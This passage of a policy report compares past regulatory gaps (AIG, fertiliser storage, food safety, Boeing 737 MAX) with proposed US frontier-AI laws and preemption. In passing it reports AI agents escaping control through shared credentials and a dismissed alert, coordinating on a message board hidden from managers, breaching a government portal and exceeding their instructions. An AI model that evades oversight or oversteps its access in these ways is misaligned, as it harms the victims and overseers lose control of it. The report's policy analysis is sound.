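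On 17 April 2013 the warehouse caught fire and about 30 tons of the fertiliser exploded. Fifteen people died, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The company had stored the fertiliser in wooden bins in a wooden building without modern fire suppression. Insured losses were about $230 million, but the company had only $1 million in liability insurance. Federal investigators announced in 2016 that someone had set the fire deliberately, though safer storage could still have prevented the explosion.

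President Obama ordered the agencies to share information and review their rules in August 2013, and Texas later gave fire marshals more power to inspect such sites. The Chemical Safety Board judged the Texas reforms "not entirely adequate", according to The Texas Tribune (2016). The Board's *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016) page still listed all 19 of its recommendations as open a year after its final report. The EPA revised its accident rules in 2017 and 2024 without adding ammonium nitrate to the substances they cover, and Congress let the Homeland Security programme expire in July 2023.

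This is the weakest reform of the four, although the gap was easy to describe and many other towns faced the same risk. Bloomberg (2014) reported that another 1,351 American facilities stored ammonium nitrate. In January 2022 a fertiliser plant with hundreds of tons of the chemical burned in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, but did not explode. The city told about 6,000 people to leave their homes.

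### Food safety

Fifteen federal agencies administer at least 30 laws on the safety and quality of American food, according to GAO. The Agriculture Department inspects meat, poultry and some egg products. The FDA is responsible for about 80 percent of the food supply, including fruit, vegetables, most seafood and dairy products.

Almost every food has a regulator, so the gaps in food safety lie in how closely each food is inspected and whether information reaches the agency that could use it. For years, the Agriculture Department inspected factories daily if they made open-faced meat sandwiches, while the FDA inspected factories that made meat sandwiches with two slices of bread about once every five years, although the risk to customers was much the same.

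In 2010, salmonella in eggs from two Iowa farms led to about 1,900 reported illnesses and the recall of more than 500 million eggs. Agriculture Department staff were grading eggs for size and quality at one of the farms, but the FDA was responsible for conditions in the hen houses and had not inspected the farm before the outbreak.

According to a later GAO report, the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 shifted the FDA's work from reacting to illnesses towards preventing them. The act also gave the agency power to order recalls, but it left the division of food safety responsibilities between agencies largely unchanged. GAO has listed food safety as a high-risk area since 2007, mainly because of this fragmentation, and called for a national strategy in 2017. GAO reported that the government had no plans for one as of January 2025.

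The evidence that fragmentation makes people ill is fairly weak. Outbreaks have continued since the 2011 law. CBS News lists one in 2024 from organic carrots, which sickened 48 people and killed one, and another from onions in McDonald's burgers, which sickened more than 100 and killed one. But nobody has shown that a different arrangement of agencies would have prevented them. Listeria in Boar's Head deli meat killed ten people in the same year, even though the Agriculture Department alone was responsible for the factory and inspectors had recorded dozens of violations there over the previous year. GAO has good evidence of inconsistent inspection and wasted effort, but much less on how many of the roughly 3,000 deaths from food poisoning each year a single agency would prevent.

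### Two regulators that had the field largely to themselves

In 2001 Britain put banks, insurers and investment firms under one supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Northern Rock, a bank the FSA supervised, relied heavily on short-term borrowing to finance mortgages. When it could no longer borrow enough this way in the summer of 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The FSA's internal auditors found that its supervisors had met the bank too rarely and had allowed three years between full assessments.

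A later FSA report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland found that the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of which concerned the financial soundness of banks. Merging the regulators had made the board responsible for everything, but it spent its time on other matters, such as the treatment of customers. The government put £45.5 billion into the bank and had lost roughly £10 billion of it when it sold its last shares in 2025.

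The FSA is an imperfect example of a sole regulator, because it shared responsibility with the Bank of England and the Treasury for the stability of the whole financial system. Each could see part of the risk, but none had both a clear duty to deal with it and the tools to do so.

Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013 with two supervisors, one for the soundness of banks and insurers and another, the Financial Conduct Authority, for how firms treat customers. It also gave a committee of the Bank of England responsibility for system-wide risk. Problems at the boundaries of regulation continued. London Capital & Finance, which the Financial Conduct Authority had authorised, sold £237 million of bonds to about 11,600 people before it collapsed in January 2019. The bonds were outside the regulated part of its business, and an independent investigation found that the regulator had paid too little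 attention to the firm as a whole. Many investors had taken the authorisation as a sign of safety. Some American compounding pharmacies had similarly advertised themselves as "FDA-registered", although the FDA had generally neither inspected nor approved their drugs.

The second case is the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft designs and had full authority over this one. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

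The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing made the software more powerful during development. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that FAA staff did not know enough about how it worked. In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the FAA had failed in its oversight.

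Other countries' regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification, so their approvals added little protection. After the second crash, they made their own decisions. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. Having several regulators therefore helped once they stopped relying on the same analysis.

A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and protects their employees who do certification work for the FAA from pressure by managers. Its effect is still hard to judge because few new designs have completed certification since. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it, though nobody died. Accident investigators blamed Boeing and criticised the FAA's oversight, but the fault was in manufacturing rather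 than in the design that the FAA had certified.

### The kinds of gap compared

| Case | Main kind of gap | Harm | Main reform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | No rule for the swaps; the parent's regulator did not use its powers | $182 billion in public support, later recovered | Swap rules; power to designate companies | Rules in force; no company designated |
| New England Compounding Center | Disputed boundary between pharmacy and manufacturing | 61 deaths by July 2013 | New category under the FDA | Clearer responsibility; little data on volume |
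| West Fertilizer | Substance missing from the main rules; another rule unenforced | 15 deaths | Order to coordinate; more state inspections | Federal accident rules still left it out in 2024 |
| US food | Uneven inspection; information not shared | No reliable total for fragmentation | Preventive duties; recall power for the FDA | Same division between agencies |
| UK Financial Services Authority | One supervisor paid too little attention; system-wide risk was shared | £45.5 billion put into one bank | Two supervisors and a stability committee | New problems at the boundary |
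| Boeing 737 MAX | Regulator relied on the manufacturer | 346 deaths | More disclosure; limits on pressure | Too early to judge |

At AIG, in Massachusetts and in West, at least one authority could probably have done more with the powers it had, so a missing rule was rarely the whole problem. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that score documents against lists of risks. Such a study of fertiliser rules in 2012 would have counted OSHA's storage standard as coverage, though there is no sign that OSHA had ever enforced it in West.

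The reforms that named a responsible authority went further than those that only asked agencies to cooperate. Congress gave the FDA authority over large compounders and the market regulators authority over swaps. After the explosion in West, Texas, the agencies agreed to share information but did not extend the main accident rules to the fertiliser. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the reforms also differed in political support.

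### Which features frontier AI shares

Frontier AI resembles these cases most closely in that a product's legal category may not match what it does. A swap functioned as insurance but was not legally insurance, and large compounders made drugs on an industrial scale while licensed as pharmacies. Similarly, a general-purpose chatbot that discusses a man's chest pain resembles a medical service but is not clearly one.

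Regulators of frontier AI also depend heavily on developers' own tests, as the FAA did on Boeing's work. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but its small evaluation unit may face some of the difficulty the OTS had in supervising AIG.

Frontier AI differs from these cases in three ways, the first of which is speed. AIG stopped selling new swaps on subprime mortgages in December 2005 and needed rescuing almost three years later. The Dodd-Frank Act followed 22 months after the rescue. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones on narrow cyber tasks, a new capability could spread to them long before a law that took as long as Dodd-Frank came into effect.

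AI models are also easy to copy. The FDA could trace the contaminated vials, and aviation authorities grounded every 737 MAX, nearly 400 aircraft, within days. A developer can withdraw a closed model just as quickly, as Anthropic did in June, but an open-weight model cannot be recalled once someone has downloaded it. Rules that apply before release therefore matter more for open-weight models than they did for steroids or aircraft, and reforms made after the first disaster would help less.

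Finally, only a few companies develop frontier models, whereas thousands of pharmacies compound drugs and more than a thousand sites stored ammonium nitrate. A regulator could keep staff at every leading American laboratory, which OSHA could never do at every fertiliser warehouse. But one developer's mistake can affect a very large number of users at once, much as one design flaw affected a whole fleet. Downstream modifiers are also as hard to inspect individually as compounding pharmacies.

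Regulators in the older industries also usually knew more about the hazard. An ammonium nitrate explosion killed almost 600 people in Texas City in 1947, and standards for sterile manufacturing were well established long before 2012. For some frontier risks, such as a model that evades its developer's control, nobody yet has a reliable test or a proven safeguard. Giving one agency clear responsibility would help, but it would not supply that knowledge.

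### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often gaps cause harm. Suppose 100 industries had equally serious gaps between regulators and four of them suffered a disaster. Inquiries would describe those four in detail, and a reader could easily conclude that gaps usually cause disasters, even though the gaps in the other 96 industries had caused no harm.

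Overlaps that work leave even less of a record. Texas regulators noticed AIG's risky investments and made the company reduce them, as a second regulator is supposed to do. The public knows about this mainly because AIG collapsed anyway. If the states had acted a year earlier and AIG had survived, the episode might have been recorded only in a few examination files.

For the same reason, these six cases cannot show whether several regulators are safer than one. That would require knowing how many industries have each arrangement and how many under each avoided disaster. Investigators also work with hindsight. A warning that stood out in 2010 may have been one of hundreds an examiner received in 2007, most of them about problems that never caused harm.

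Evidence collected routinely is less exposed to this bias. GAO's audits of food safety did not depend on a single catastrophe, which may be one reason their findings are less dramatic. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have sent confidential reports of near misses to a NASA programme, so researchers can study dangerous situations in which someone prevented a crash. Frontier AI has no comparable collection, because the state reporting laws mostly apply only after someone has been harmed.

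## Proposals for closing the gaps and the evidence for each

In older industries, reforms that named a responsible authority went further than those that only asked agencies to cooperate, but most came after a disaster. Several current proposals would name an authority responsible for frontier AI before a disaster happens. The most detailed are bills in Congress, which has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

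### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day and lists no further action as of September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session on the bill in September and new language on containing models. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

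Three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. As of 14 September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

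| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee as of September | No text by 14 September 2026 |
| Companies covered | Trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have revenue above $50 million | Trained a model above 10^26 FLOP; more duties for those that spend and earn more | Developers of the most advanced models |
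| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Not public |
| Response to an urgent danger | Auditors must refer it to the Attorney General | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict the model | The government can block a release |
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any model, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | State AI laws, to an unknown extent |

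The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close several gaps in the state laws. Any company that has trained a model above the compute threshold could be fined for failing to report an incident, whereas California's penalties apply only to large developers. Large developers would also have to publish how they secure their model weights. The bill counts a company as large if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. This definition would probably cover a company with $400 million in annual revenue from a model above the threshold, while California's does not. But a start-up that had spent $5 billion and had $40 million in revenue over the three years would not need a framework or an audit.

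The bill would not address capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official must consider improvements in training efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can designate a smaller model. The June draft had dropped the condition that a catastrophe come from a single incident. The bill restores it, so a long series of unconnected frauds would again fall outside the definition.

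The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and report to the company and the government at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

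In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that auditors paid by developers will tend to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He expects this under Illinois's law, which gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. The federal licence in the FRONTIER Act would help, because the Under Secretary could revoke it if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately safe. But the Act would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing the licence would have to be their main incentive to be rigorous.

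The government could do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch, since there are about five frontier laboratories to cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also proposes starting with government assessors, and gradually transferring the work if a healthy private market develops. Both approaches require enough government staff. The Institute examines a framework in which the testing centre CAISI must evaluate every model before release, but developers can go ahead if it misses a deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models could be released without being evaluated.

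### A power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show enough evidence for the order. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. Courts could review final orders but could hear only constitutional challenges to provisional ones, so a company might lose more than a month of sales before a judge considered the case.

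This would close the gap that led officials to use export controls against Fable and Mythos in June. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, an order under the bill would have to explain the danger and state what would end the restrictions.

The bill also partly addresses the dispute over whether a model is dangerous if other models have the same capabilities. It excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's argument that other public models could find the same software flaws would be weaker under the bill. However, the bill counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a rival's public model is available to everyone.

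The bill would narrow the separation between testing and restricting models but not end it. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, but could act without their agreement. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, a final order would have to apply them, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage officials from stretching an existing rule again, although they could still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as access by foreign intelligence services. It could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which two other House members proposed in July. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting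 the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security could use its power against an imminent catastrophic risk only if the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders.

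Open-weight models would remain a problem. An order would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights before the order could keep using them.

### How preemption could open a gap

The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate use. That distinction is hard to apply because training causes many of the harms that appear in use. Suppose a state finds that a model manipulates lonely elderly users into sending money to strangers. The state could regulate the companies that offer the model as a companion, but only the developer can retrain it. If the state required retraining, a court might treat the law as a regulation of development. Federal law would not fill the gap, because its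 duties for frontier AI concern catastrophes.

Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which states could not regulate in that way. He concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft had no child safety provisions to replace it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office accompanying the draft listed the laws it would displace, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

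The FRONTIER Act is narrower and displaces state requirements only on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate use and enforce general laws, so California could continue its suit against OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this as matching preemption to the functions that the federal law takes over.

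The federal duty to report incidents applies only to frontier models, but the preemption clause covers state reporting rules for any "AI model". Suppose someone steals the weights of a protein-design model that a company trained with 6 × 10^23 operations. The company would have no federal duty to report the theft, and the clause, read literally, would prevent a state from creating one specifically for AI developers. The gap would grow if the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold. Limiting the clause to frontier models would close it.

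Timing could create another gap. Large developers would not need a federal framework until at least a year after the bill became law, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. The preemption clause has no such delay, and it would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A court might read that phrase as leaving existing state laws in force, but Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets. If the sponsors' reading prevailed, those states could not enforce their acts, even before the federal duties began.

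Critics raised a similar objection to the June draft. One said in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* that the draft would override state action in favour of federal frameworks that did not yet exist.

### The case for one national rule

A single federal law would have advantages. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules and give developers clarity. Obernolte and Trahan also argued in an op-ed, which DLA Piper quotes, that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50.

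Bullock also argues that no state agency has resources comparable to those of the Commerce Department, which has decades of experience in writing and enforcing technical rules. This capacity matters because a company can comply with California's law by publishing very little. Bullock cites xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in general terms. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for such documents.

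The states would also lose less protection than it appears, because their three laws share the same thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would preserve some overlap in enforcement by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue under the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A state could act if the federal government was slow, but a later federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

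The larger loss would be future state laws. For this reason, Bullock considered the June draft worse than no law, though he thought its federal framework was the best anyone had publicly introduced. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he feared that the country might be stuck with a 2026 framework as models became more dangerous. He would support a direct exchange of existing state frontier laws for equivalent federal ones. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this, but unlike the June draft, it sets no date for preemption to end, so an indifferent Commerce Department could leave the subject badly covered for years.

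Congress could reduce duplicate incident reporting without preempting state law. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's. The Office could withdraw its approval if the federal standard later became too weak. This approach does not cover SB 53's other duties, and it depends on each state adopting a similar provision.

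### Regulating the developer as a whole

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier AI regulation apply to certain companies rather than certain models. A law might cover every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. The regulator would examine how each company manages its risks, including security, staff and internal use.

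This approach would cover a wealthy developer whose most dangerous model falls just below the compute threshold, and would avoid some of the arguments about when a new version becomes a new model. OpenAI's escapes support looking at the whole company. The failures included shared credentials, a dismissed alert and managers who did not know about the agents' message board, none of which a test of the finished model would have revealed.

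The FRONTIER Act partly matches Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because it bases many of a company's duties on how much the company spends on AI. But those duties apply only if the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could omit that condition.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would do little about small organisations. An academic group with a specialised biological model, or someone who spends $3,000 removing a model's safeguards, would remain far below any sensible spending threshold. The approach therefore works best alongside DNA screening and rules for particular uses. AIG's history also shows that a supervisor responsible for a whole company may still fail to look for the right danger.

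### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protection throughout development. The request came near the end of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers would have time to act.

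The FRONTIER Act would go further by removing the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. The table shows how the current law and both proposals would apply to known cases and one hypothetical theft, assuming that each involves an unreleased frontier model.

| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's request | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Probably, as loss of control |
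| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | No | Probably | Probably, as loss of control |
| Takeover of the German wiki | No | Probably not, unless it exposed confidential information | Arguable |
| Theft of weights in which nobody is hurt | No | No, if a person stole them | Yes |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No | No | Doubtful |

OpenAI's wording covers the July incident that embarrassed the company but leaves out much else, including damage to a developer's own systems. The FRONTIER Act's wording is broader but less clear, because the bill does not define "loss of control". A developer could argue that an agent that exceeded its instructions for ten minutes was never out of control.

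A wider definition would produce more reports. If the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted are typical, five developers might file several hundred, most of them minor. A federal office could manage that number. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every developer's report and to give Congress anonymised summaries each year from 2028. This would be the closest equivalent in frontier AI to aviation's collection of near-miss reports. But the same reports would go to any state attorney general who asked to receive them. A developer might be slow to decide that an event qualified, because reporting it could lead to a lawsuit.

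A shorter reporting deadline would only partly reduce delays. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and the company notified Services Australia on 10 September. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have moved that notification forward by about 26 days. The earlier delay came from not noticing the breach, and reducing it requires better monitoring. The FRONTIER Act also requires a report to the US government, not to the foreign victim.

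### A coordinating council or an agency for what is left

Freeman and Rossi's research on shared authority supports mandatory consultation between agencies and joint rules where merging the agencies is unrealistic. For frontier AI, a council could bring together the officials responsible for export controls, cybersecurity, biosecurity, medicine and finance. If a hospital, a bank and a retailer reported the same flaw in a model to different regulators, the council could connect the reports. Britain's digital regulators already have a forum of this kind, though its members keep separate powers.

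A council would not help much if none of its members had authority over the problem. Its members might also wait for one another to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Even a council with the power to close gaps may not use it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, for example, currently designates no company for supervision. After the explosion in West, Texas, the agencies cooperated but still left the fertiliser outside the main accident rules.

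Giving one agency authority over AI risks that no other regulator covers would settle who has to act. The agency could investigate new risks and either write temporary rules or assign the matter to another regulator. This would be the most direct remedy for risks that nobody has listed, but Congress would have to define the power carefully. Bullock notes that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws, and a company could challenge almost any use of a power over "other AI risks". The agency might also have too many responsibilities and neglect important ones, as the Financial Services Authority did with the soundness of banks.

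Australia plans a dedicated AI regulator, with legislation due in 2027. The Medicare case supports the idea, because several public bodies had to investigate together and relied on OpenAI for most of the facts. A regulator could require companies with Australian customers to keep records and notify victims promptly. It would still have little power over a developer with no business in the country, and if it can only advise other departments, it will face the same limits as a council.

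### Liability as a backstop

Liability can cover harms that no legislator foresaw. The Institute for Security and Technology calls it the hardest part of a federal framework to define, and favours liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. Such an exemption would weaken liability for the harms those rules had missed. The FRONTIER Act contains no such exemption and leaves general state law in place. The Illinois liability bill of February 2026 would instead shield most developers that publish certain documents.

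The threat of a lawsuit works best when a known company causes serious but affordable damage to someone who can prove it, and is weaker for the largest risks. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and its model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is only $50 million, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the disaster. There was a smaller version of this problem in West, Texas, where the fertiliser company's liability insurance covered only a tiny part of the damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference, but insurers have little data for pricing such events.

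The backstop also does not cover very small harms, because victims rarely sue when a lawyer would cost more than they lost. It therefore mainly covers mid-sized harms, where victims have enough reason to sue and developers have enough money to pay.

### The case for accepting fragmentation

Some of these gaps may be better left open. General laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection already cover many harms that lack an AI rule, and each new regime adds burdens. Regulators who know a field may also do better than a central agency that tries to cover everything.

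Fragmentation also has benefits. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy", where modest laws based on industry practice succeeded and stricter bills failed. These experiments have already been useful, since the federal drafts borrow heavily from the laws that passed. Separate authorities can also disagree, which helps when one of them is wrong. Other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did, but a single AI regulator that misjudged a model would have nobody to contradict it. Distrust of broad preemption extends well beyond AI safety advocates. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

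OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. This keeps compliance simple, but compatible laws tend to leave the same risks uncovered, which removes much of the benefit of having several regulators.

Others consider overlap the greater problem. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a developer in 2027 might have to report the incident to California within 15 days, to the EU within five days, and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours if it met their definition. The engineers who have to explain the incident for these reports are often the same people trying to stop it.

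Compliance costs are a heavier burden for smaller companies. If each of five regimes cost $2 million a year to comply with, the total would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 2 percent for one that earns $500 million. Applying the most expensive duties only above a high threshold would spare smaller competitors but leave some dangerous models with fewer checks.

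The best evidence that overlapping rules can reduce safety comes from biological testing, which export controls can delay when foreign experts take part. In that case, removing or narrowing a rule would close a gap. This argument is weaker for the state frontier AI laws, which mostly require similar documents from the same few companies. Complying with one of these laws rarely makes it harder to comply with another.
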